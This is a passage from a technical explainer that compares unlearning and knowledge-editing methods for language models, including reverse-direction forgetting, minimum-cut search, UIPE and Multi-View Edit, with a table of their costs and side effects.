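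This method installs facts but does not remove them. Its reverse key belongs to the new tail, England, so the old link from France to Paris may survive. To adapt it for unlearning, a researcher could store a refusal under both the head and the old tail. For the Curie triple, the second key would combine Warsaw with the wording of "born in", so the refusal might not affect other kinds of facts about the city. It would probably also block answers about Tarski and Mandelbrot, because the question "Who was born in Warsaw?" produces the same key for all three people.

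### What each method costs

The methods differ in how much they remove and in what a developer has to know beforehand:

| Method | Extra facts to remove | Effect on other knowledge | Extra computation | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way forget set | None, only the inverse of each target | Little in the Challenger test, unknown for many-to-one relations | Training on the added questions | A list of inverse relations |
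| Minimum cut | About 1.4 per target on Qwen | Locality usually lower than for the target alone | A search of 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma | A search that finds the important paths and a reliable judge |
| Larger weight change (UIPE) | None | A slight loss of general ability in the test on invented people | Almost none | Similar gradients for the target and related facts |
| Multi-View Edit | None, since it adds facts | Little on other subjects, unknown for the tail | Fitting a value for each direction | Statements with the head, relation and tail marked |

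A two-way forget set requires much less information than deep unlearning. It needs one inverse for each relation, whereas Wu and colleagues needed 48 rules for family relations alone. DUMIC replaces the rules with a search and a judge, so it can find connections that nobody wrote down, but it can't cut a path that the search missed. It also became less effective with more targets. Its average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200, perhaps because the search found fewer of the paths to the added targets.

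For a one-to-one relation such as "capital of", adding the inverse question takes little extra work and should come first, since blocking longer chains of inference to the fact achieves little if the model can still state it in reverse. For place of birth, a developer would first need to check that adding the inverse question doesn't also make the model forget other people born in the same city.
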